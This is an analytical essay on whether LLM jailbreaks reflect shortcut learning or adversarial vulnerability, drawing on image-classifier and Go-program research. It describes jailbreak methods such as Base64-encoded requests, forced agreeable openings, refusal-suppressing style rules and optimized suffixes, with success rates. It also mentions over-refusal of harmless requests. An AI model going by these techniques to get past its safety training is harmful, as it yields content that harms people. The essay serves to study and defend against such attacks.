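# Whether jailbreak success shows shortcut reliance or adversarial vulnerability

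## Two explanations of a successful attack

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model nearly all of its abilities, but the resulting model is a poor assistant. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) notes that such a model tends not to follow instructions, probably because internet text contains few instructions paired with answers, and that it reproduces the bias, toxicity and profanity of its sources. It may also contain knowledge that its developers don't want it to give to the public.

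Safety training is the later, much smaller stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence. People write a modest number of ideal replies, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare alternative replies and mark the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score well with the reward model. For a harmful request, the high-scoring reply is a refusal. The model receives examples and scores but no definition of harm, so it has to develop its own way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

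A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request that its training taught it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) start with a prompt P that the model should refuse, submit a modified prompt P′, and count the attack as a success if the reply is on topic for P. The share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds is its attack success rate (ASR), which is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made and how the replies were judged. Wei and colleagues labeled every reply by hand and did not grade the replies for accuracy. With no attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of 32 harmful requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. Under the most effective single attack on each model, the figures were 94% and 84%. Both models are long obsolete, but the paper's account of why such attacks work is still the usual starting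 point.

A figure like 94% has two possible explanations, which differ on what rule the model learned. One is that the model learned to refuse based on surface cues rather than harm itself, and the attack removed those cues. Surface cues are features of wording, format or position that go along with harmfulness in the training data but don't make a request harmful. The other explanation is that the model learned something close to the intended rule but has a fragility that neural networks show even when they generalize well. The two explanations call for different repairs and have different implications for some critics' argument that jailbreaks prove a model misaligned.

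### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of the first idea. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data indicated which rule people intended.

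Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which examples they work on. Some rules work only on the training examples. Others also work on new examples from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary benchmark tests. A smaller group also works when the distribution changes, for instance when a cow stands on a beach instead of on grass. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the ordinary benchmark but fails when the distribution changes.

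*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a clear example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model can get this right by understanding the passive, or by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. But under the word-overlap rule, "The judge paid the actor" would also imply "The actor paid the judge," which is wrong. Of the 392,702 examples in the MNLI training set, 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could keep the overlap rule and add a second shortcut under which such a negation means "contradiction."

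McCoy and colleagues then built a test set on which the overlap rule, and two narrower versions of it, would fail half the time. Four models that scored well on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, mostly scored below 10% on the cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored zero on simple swaps of subject and object. Human annotators also found the test hard, but they erred about equally often whether the rule gave the right answer or the wrong one, so difficulty does not explain the models' errors.

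Two details matter for jailbreaks. First, other experiments had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so the model probably had the information it needed, but its training data did not require it to use that information. Second, adding 30,000 counterexamples to the training set, about 8% of its original size, largely fixed the failure. Most of the models then did very well on the new test, though the improvement carried over only partly to sentence types left out of the counterexamples.

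Single words can serve as shortcuts too. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, a 2018 paper, found that "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of the contradiction label, because annotators who needed a false sentence tended to negate a true one. Safety training could create a similar shortcut. If harmful requests in the training data nearly always contain alarming words and harmless ones seldom do, a model will score well by refusing requests that contain those words. A model with that rule should comply with harmful requests in mild language and refuse harmless ones in alarming language. The second error is common and is known as over-refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several benchmarks that document it, along with work that traces it to attention on harmful words. This is good evidence that words push models toward refusal, but it doesn't establish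 whether other features do too.

### Adversarial vulnerability

The second explanation comes from research on image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe inputs altered slightly, in the worst possible way for a given network, so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. This is puzzling because these networks do well on images they have never seen. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggests this could be because adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to nearly every test case, much as there are rational numbers close to every point on the number line.

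Let $f$ be the rule a network has learned, $f^*$ the rule its developers intended, and $D$ the distribution of its training inputs. Whether an attack succeeds because of shortcut reliance or adversarial vulnerability, $f$ and $f^*$ agree on nearly all new inputs drawn from $D$.

- If $f$ is a shortcut, there is another distribution $D'$ of ordinary inputs on which cue and meaning part, and there the error $\Pr_{x\sim D'}[f(x)\neq f^*(x)]$ is large. Someone who suspects the cue can write such inputs down without ever consulting the network.
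- If $f$ is only adversarially vulnerable, the error stays small on new ordinary inputs as well. But for most inputs $x$ there is some permitted change $\delta$, one that leaves the right answer as it was, for which $f(x+\delta)$ is wrong. Which $\delta$ works depends on the particular $f$, and finding it may take a search against the network.

A shortcut fails on inputs that anyone might send, while an adversarial failure may go unnoticed until somebody searches for it. But a search can find a shortcut just as easily, so a successful search does not show which kind of failure it found.

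A failed search for an adversarial input also doesn't show that none exists. Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which they could guarantee that an adversarial text input existed, and the best text attacks of 2023 still failed to find it. They also state the general expectation that, for any trained network and any chosen behavior, it is almost always possible to construct an input that produces the behavior. If that is right, we could predict that a jailbreak exists without knowing how the model learned to refuse.

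The two explanations partly overlap, even in the source. Geirhos and colleagues write that adversarial examples can "at least partly" count as a consequence of shortcut learning, since the tiny changes often alter patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images (called non-robust features). The idea of an adversarial example is also hard to apply to language models. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the right answer is clear. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, points out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish adversarial examples, which make a model commit an error, from jailbreaks, which draw out something the model can do but has learned to withhold.

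### When another tendency outweighs refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and only one of them resembles a shortcut.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some successful attacks to mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can understand some forms of input that it was not trained to refuse. The paper's main example is a request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful requests when both request and answer were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. The ability to read Base64 made GPT-4 more vulnerable to the attack. As with shortcuts, refusal failed to carry over to a new distribution, but this is weaker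 evidence of shortcut reliance than it may seem. An encoded request is very different from ordinary input, and its success does not identify any particular cue that the model had been relying on in plain English.

The other failure mode is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One attack gets the model to open its reply agreeably, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 complied with 22% of requests under this attack, and with 6% when the experimenters substituted a neutral greeting. Another attack imposed style rules that exclude the usual refusal phrases. It succeeded on 25% of requests, and on none when the experimenters reversed the rules. The content of the added instructions therefore mattered, not just their presence. Wei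 and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. In InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, the reinforcement learning stage rewarded preferred replies but also penalized drift from the original model and loss of skill on pretraining text.

This amounts to a third explanation. The model may have the right rule, apply it correctly to the request, and still comply because something else it learned outweighed the rule in that case. This can happen even when no surface cue is missing and nobody has searched for an unusual string.

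Some evidence from inside models fits this. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a jailbreak that works by triggering continuation. It sorts influential attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by whether switching them off raised or lowered the attack's success. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 16% of requests in one benchmark. Amplifying three "safety heads" fivefold cut this to 4.4%, and amplifying three "continuation heads" raised it to 64.2%. These results are partly expected, since the heads were chosen for effects of this kind, but a control with random heads partly addresses this concern. On another benchmark, a steering method that used the opposition between the two groups reduced success from 26% to 11%, while the same method with random heads reduced it only to 24%. The study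 covers two small models and one kind of jailbreak.

Real attacks combine these mechanisms. The most successful ones in Wei and colleagues' experiments used both pressure to comply and unfamiliar forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which applies the same two categories to literary disguises, acknowledges that both mechanisms probably operate at once. Optimized strings don't fit neatly into either category. Vassilev and colleagues list automated search attacks separately and apply the two failure modes only to manual methods.

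### Attacks on circuitry and attacks on what training left open

In a short forum comment, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau finds both terms in the title unhelpful and instead classifies attacks by what they exploit. Cognition attacks exploit the model's own circuitry. A capable network contains many generally useful components, and an attacker with enough freedom over the input can find ways to recombine them pathologically. Optimized suffixes, which are strings that an automated search finds and appends to a request, are cognition attacks. Generalization attacks exploit the training process, which never fully specified the desired behavior. Pfau's example is a dangerous request from someone who says that their life depends on the answer. Training on ordinary questions does not determine how the model should respond to such a request.

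This division is useful because it leads to predictions. More ordinary training data should steadily reduce generalization attacks, but its effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Defenses that reword or filter the user's input should help against many cognition attacks, because they disrupt the fragile prompts those attacks rely on. These defenses should do little against generalization attacks, which exploit gaps in what the model learned.

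Pfau's category of generalization attacks includes shortcuts but is wider, since the plea about a threatened life need not involve a misleading cue. Adversarial vulnerability corresponds fairly well to cognition attacks. But attacks are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Pfau classifies Base64 as a cognition attack, while Wei and colleagues treat it as the leading case of mismatched generalization. Resolving that disagreement would require evidence beyond the input, such as whether more safety training in plain language also makes the model refuse encoded requests.

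### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the explanations apart in a given case. None is decisive alone.

If a search for attacks also defeats networks that clearly do their job well, its success against a language model is weak evidence that the model's refusals are shallow. This comparison depends on how good the evidence is that those networks are competent. Geirhos and colleagues caution that a high benchmark score may itself rest on a shortcut, so the networks should also have done well on new kinds of ordinary input.

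If the model relies on a shortcut, plain rewording should succeed without any search, provided the new wording drops the cue and keeps the harm. Adversarial vulnerability by itself does not imply this. The rewording has to be plain because a role-play or a plea adds pressure to comply, which brings in the third explanation. The number of versions the attacker tried also matters, since choosing the best of many rewordings for each request is a crude search. When Wei and colleagues counted a success wherever any of 28 attacks worked, the attacks succeeded on all 32 requests against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

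One test is to remove the suspected shortcut and see whether the attack still works, as in the retraining experiment of McCoy and colleagues. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies this idea to safety. It trains 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with a method meant to remove spurious cues, then tests them on attacks that the training did not include. The average share of attacks that the models withstood rose from 82.7% to 91.7% with supervised fine-tuning and from 92.7% to 97.7% with reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain was 16 points against one rewording attack and 3 points against optimized suffixes, about what one would expect if shortcuts mattered mainly for rewording. With reinforcement learning, the order reversed, with gains of 4 points against the rewording attack and 11 against suffixes. These gains show that the training helped, but it is harder to show that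 it helped by removing a cue rather than by strengthening refusal in general. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format, which suggests that its developers had stopped the attacks by teaching it a new surface cue.

If a model internally registers that a request is harmful but complies anyway, competition explains the attack's success better than missing cues do. Deng and colleagues tested this by requiring models to accept harmful requests and reject harmless ones, which separates judging a request from refusing it. Switching off the safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat recognized from 89% to 51.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share stayed at 97.1%. The heads that held back the attack in Llama had therefore helped it recognize harm, whereas those in Qwen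 seem to have mainly carried out the refusal.

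## Image classifiers that generalize and can still be fooled

A classifier can do well on new inputs and still fail under a tiny, well-chosen change. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers according to the score's sign. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel in a 100-by-100 grayscale picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each input with a positive weight by 0.02 and lower each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 2. If the attacker instead tosses a coin for the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times less.

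Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula: if each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, and the $n$ weights have an average size of $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon mn$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on each stays the same. This also explains why random noise is a poor defense. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarially altered handwritten digits. Adding random noise to its training pictures resulted in an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures with their correct labels, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

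The weights in the example may even be the best possible. Suppose each input carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the class shifts it by only 0.02, toward the sign of its weight in one class and away from it in the other. Any single input is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the total score averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier gets about 98% of new cases right, and no other rule would do better. Changing each input by 0.04 against the class's shift, which is far less than the noise, reverses the averages, and the classifier then gets about 98% wrong. Real classifiers behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, which left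 the digits readable, it misclassified 99%.

So a classifier can do well on real inputs and still be fragile, but its rule must differ from the true one. If the two rules were identical, any change that flipped the classifier's answer would flip the right answer too. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that when both rules are linear, adversarial examples exist if the input lies further from the true rule's boundary than from the classifier's, or if the two boundaries point in very different directions. Whether the classifier in the example is wrong about the altered inputs depends on what makes an answer right. It is wrong if people decide the right answer and they don't notice a change of 0.04.

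Goodfellow and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from the earlier findings in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the true underlying concepts and had built a "Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring data. But the linear argument does not support that conclusion by itself, because it leaves open whether the many small weights reflect noise or real patterns in the data.

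### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights often reflect real patterns in the data. They assume two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $D$.

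- A feature is **useful** if it goes along with the label on average: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[y\cdot f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$.
- It is **robustly useful** if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst permitted change: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes.
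- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is clearly useful on ordinary data but the worst permitted change makes its average correlation with the label negative.

The score in the worked example is a useful feature, but it is non-robust against an attacker who may change each input by 0.04. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features. It lowers the network's error using any feature in the data that helps, whether that is the fine grain of a picture or a pair of ears.

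To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data but not the training procedure. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. In one experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build a "robust" dataset. For each training picture, they picked another picture at random and adjusted it step by step until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They then gave the adjusted picture the original's label. The features that the robust network used now matched the label, while other features came from the random starting picture and should have been unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

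They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each dataset and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, with and without an attack. Attack size here is the Euclidean length of the whole change to a picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
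| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset withstood the smaller attack about half the time, even though its training included no attacked pictures. So ordinary networks are vulnerable partly because of their training data. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later work explains why.

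In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training picture, made a small adversarial change that led an ordinary network to classify the picture as that class, and relabeled the picture to match. They chose the class at random in one version of the dataset and used the next class in a fixed order in the other, so that every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog." To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on it and tested that network on normal pictures with correct labels.

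The network trained on random relabeling got 63.3% of the normal pictures right, and the one trained on fixed relabeling got 43.7%. Guessing would have scored 10%. On a version of ImageNet (a much larger photo collection) grouped into nine broad classes such as dog and bird, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Networks trained on the correct labels scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the ImageNet version.

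A network can learn what deer look like from pictures of cats because the adversarial change added fine patterns that also occur in real pictures of deer. An ordinary network associates these patterns with deer, and a new network that links them with the label "deer" can recognize many real deer correctly. Learning the patterns would not help with real deer if they were quirks of the ordinary network. Under the fixed relabeling, the new network recognizes deer without having seen any picture of a deer labeled "deer."

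The fixed relabeling gives stronger evidence because, under random relabeling, the adversarial change might add faint traces of features that people also use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a linear classifier on provably robust features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the randomly relabeled pictures, so some of the original result may come from such traces. It reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the pictures with fixed relabeling.

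Fixed relabeling also makes visible shape misleading. A network could fit its training data perfectly by learning that cat-shaped things are "deer," and would then get normal pictures wrong. To measure how far this happened, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network against the shifted labels. Its answers matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of test pictures and the true labels on 43.7%. When they used a robust network to make the changes, so that the changes carried few predictive fine patterns, the matches were 65.5% for the shifted labels and 5.8% for the true ones. So when predictive fine patterns were available, the new network relied on them more than on visible shape, even though shape predicted the training labels perfectly.

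### Attacks that carry no feature

Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting points, still answered correctly. The search succeeded 98.6% of the time. The resulting pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures from the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabeling experiment with the new pictures. The network trained on them got only 2.5% of normal pictures right and agreed with the shifted labels on 75.9%. The changes contained nothing it could use to recognize real objects, so it learned from the visible shapes.

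Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning faults of a particular classifier rather than properties of the data. One kind of bug can arise in a toy problem where a classifier must tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the pictures mislabeled. A simple linear rule solves this problem and withstands very large changes to the pictures. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 pictures until it fit nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. The fragility came from memorizing the wrong labels, and the data contained no fragile pattern that would have helped the network classify new pictures.

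Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that bugs do exist and that they had never meant to claim otherwise. They argued that removing bugs will not end adversarial vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful features that an attacker can flip. They added that Nakkiran's results support their earlier proposal that adversarial changes carry over from one network to another when the networks have learned the same features. In those results, networks learned nothing from the changes that failed to carry over.

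Nakkiran also objects to how Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Nakkiran argues that every dataset has non-robust features under their definition, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow such artificial combinations, but the relabeling experiment does not depend on them. If the attack had flipped only a useless part of such a combination, the new network would have failed on normal pictures.

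*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each kind of example is by showing each attacked picture to other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If their average answer moved about as far as it would between real pictures of the two classes, the attack had changed shared features. If it hardly moved, the attack had exploited a bug. Attacks that moved the average answer by less than a tenth of the normal distance between classes made up 64.3% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by one step on a 255-step scale, 39.6% at three steps and 0.2% at eight steps, the standard limit in CIFAR-10 tests. Standard attacks at that limit therefore work almost entirely by changing features that separately trained networks share. The cutoff of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues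 expect a continuum between the two kinds, but the trend is steep enough that another cutoff would not change the conclusion.

The two kinds of adversarial picture also respond to different treatments. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and color changes, 85.7% of the adversarial pictures built not to fool other networks went back to their correct label, while ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. A training method that penalizes sharp changes in a network's error cut the share of bugs at one step from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the network's features harder to alter, but adversarial training made them about four times harder to alter.

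The same measure helps explain why ordinary training on the robust dataset produces a less robust network than adversarial training does. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on such a dataset kept 2.0% accuracy at eight steps, while an adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks had changed predictive features, and bugs accounted for few of the failures. This means that either non-robust features had survived in the "robust" pictures or ordinary training had found new ones there.

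### Whether a non-robust feature is a shortcut

Non-robust features and typical shortcuts both predict the labels of new pictures, but a shortcut stops predicting them once its cue no longer matches what the label means. Telling the two apart therefore depends on whether the feature still predicts labels when the pictures change.

Some evidence suggests that these features are real regularities. Ilyas and colleagues tested their relabeled networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of pictures on which ordinary classifiers do somewhat worse. The networks scored 55% after random relabeling and 44% after fixed relabeling, so the patterns they had learned were not peculiar to one set of photographs.

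Results on medical images are less favorable. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random relabeling on five collections of scans and tissue images. On the tissue images, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers then blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast. On the tissue images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which relied less on non-robust features, started lower but fell less, from 76.08% to 45.78%. Four of the five collections showed this pattern.

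Judged by how they hold up under a changed distribution, then, non-robust features often do behave like shortcuts. But blurring a picture mostly removes fine patterns, whereas in McCoy and colleagues' test of the word-overlap rule, the cue was fully present and pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier may fail on a blurred tissue image because useful detail is missing, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it relied on the wrong features.

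A closer parallel would be an ordinary picture whose fine patterns point to the wrong class. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such pictures among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. An ordinary network misclassified 2,140 of them (4.28%) that an adversarially trained network got right. Filtering out fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of these. This fits the idea that fine patterns had misled it, but the figure probably overstates the effect, because the pictures were chosen from those the network got wrong and almost any alteration would correct some of them. Trimming 2% from the edges moved about a third of the pictures out of the group and a similar number of others into it. The reverse case was also more common, with only the ordinary network right on 10% of the 50,000 pictures.

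Whether these features count as shortcuts depends on what the network was supposed to learn. If its task is to predict the labels of new pictures from the same source, a fine pattern that reliably marks deer is a legitimate cue, and ignoring it would lower accuracy. If its task is to classify pictures as people do, using what people can see, the same pattern is a shortcut, however well it predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because the requirement that two pictures differing only in fine grain get the same label comes from people rather than from the data.

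A shortcut can also withstand small changes to the image. Engstrom and colleagues mention a network that links green backgrounds with frogs. A person can see a green background, and a tiny change to the pixels won't remove it, so it is a robust feature. It is also a shortcut, because a frog can appear against any background. A successful attack tests only whether a feature resists small changes, not whether it is relevant to the intended concept.

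A language model trained to refuse harmful requests is meant to judge them by the human concept of harm. Relying on a pattern that predicted harmfulness perfectly but meant nothing to people would therefore be a flaw. It would differ from refusing requests because they contain the word "bomb," since the model could still judge ordinary requests correctly however people worded them.

### The record of defenses

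Image classification should be a favorable case for defenders. The right answers are clear, the permitted changes are easy to define, and anyone can test a defense with the method used to train networks, by following the slope of the error with respect to the picture instead of the weights. Yet in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini estimated that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. One defense from a leading security conference had 92% accuracy, which appeared to rise when its designers attacked it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

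The best defenses have done better, but they have improved slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether more computing power would solve the problem for CIFAR-10. They trained on up to 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, up from a previous best of 71%. They predicted from the trend across their networks that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the chips then in use.

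Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, on which a perfect score is neither possible nor desirable. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also level off near 90%. In about a tenth of attacked pictures, the change had made the original label a poor description, so that a "horse," for example, no longer looked like one. These pictures aren't adversarial examples in the intended sense, because the attack changed the right answer along with the network's answer.

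The best accuracy under attack has hardly improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 defended networks from RobustBench, the main public ranking, whose newest entry dates from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. For ImageNet, where the attack can change each pixel only half as much, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%. No defended network in the review matches the best undefended networks on unaltered pictures, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Some of that difference comes from network design, but defended networks still average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below undefended networks of similar design, depending on the test. One would expect this gap if ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features and adversarial training discourages the use of those features.

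Even a network trained specifically against this attack, on a task with ten classes, thus loses 18 points to it. A successful search is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a language model learned to refuse for the wrong reasons. Carlini expects defenses for language models to be harder to check than those for images, because nobody can write down a formula for whether a reply explains how to build a bomb. But Carlini also allows that building them may be easier, since a prompt can be changed in far fewer ways than a picture.

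## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Strong play at Go leaves less doubt about what a program learned than a high score on an image benchmark does. The rules determine who has won, and the best programs have been stronger than any human player for years. If a search can still find a reliable way to beat such a program, general weakness at Go is unlikely to be the reason.

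In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two opposing groups are trapped against each other and neither has two eyes, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured.

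Most groups are shaped like a line or a branching tree. A cyclic group forms a closed loop, usually with some enemy stones inside. The same capture rules apply to it as to any other group, but large loops are rare in normal play.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network, which learned by playing against itself, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a 2022 version. They estimated that without search it played like a top-100 European player, and that with 128 visits per move it played better than any human.

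### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's network started from random weights. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. A Go program searching ahead normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary used KataGo's. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

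The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed in turn and won on points. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The new adversary won by capturing large cyclic groups. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% when it searched 4,096 visits per move. Against the original program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end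 consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake at a million visits and let it search for a billion, but it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards. A member of the research team who was new to Go beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a novice. In a typical game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary then placed a few stones that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded them with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even a beginner might find, but its estimated chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

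People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, which was based on KataGo. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

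The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, partly because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. But a player of its general strength should win almost no games against either program. The expert also beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, which suggests that the weakness is common and that the adversary was poor at exploiting it in unfamiliar opponents.

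### What goes wrong with loops

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*. A network could estimate a group's strength with a rule roughly like this one, which starts anywhere in the group, follows its stones in every direction, and adds up the liberties until the stones run out. This works for a line or a tree. In a large loop the stones never run out, so the rule counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a loop has six liberties and the stones around it have nine. The loop is losing the race to capture, but a network that counts the loop's liberties twice gets twelve and evaluates the loop as winning.

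Wu estimates that such a rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when the rule miscounts, the group is often safe for other reasons, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more difficult rule. The rule closely fits the definition of a shortcut, and anyone can set up a position where it fails.

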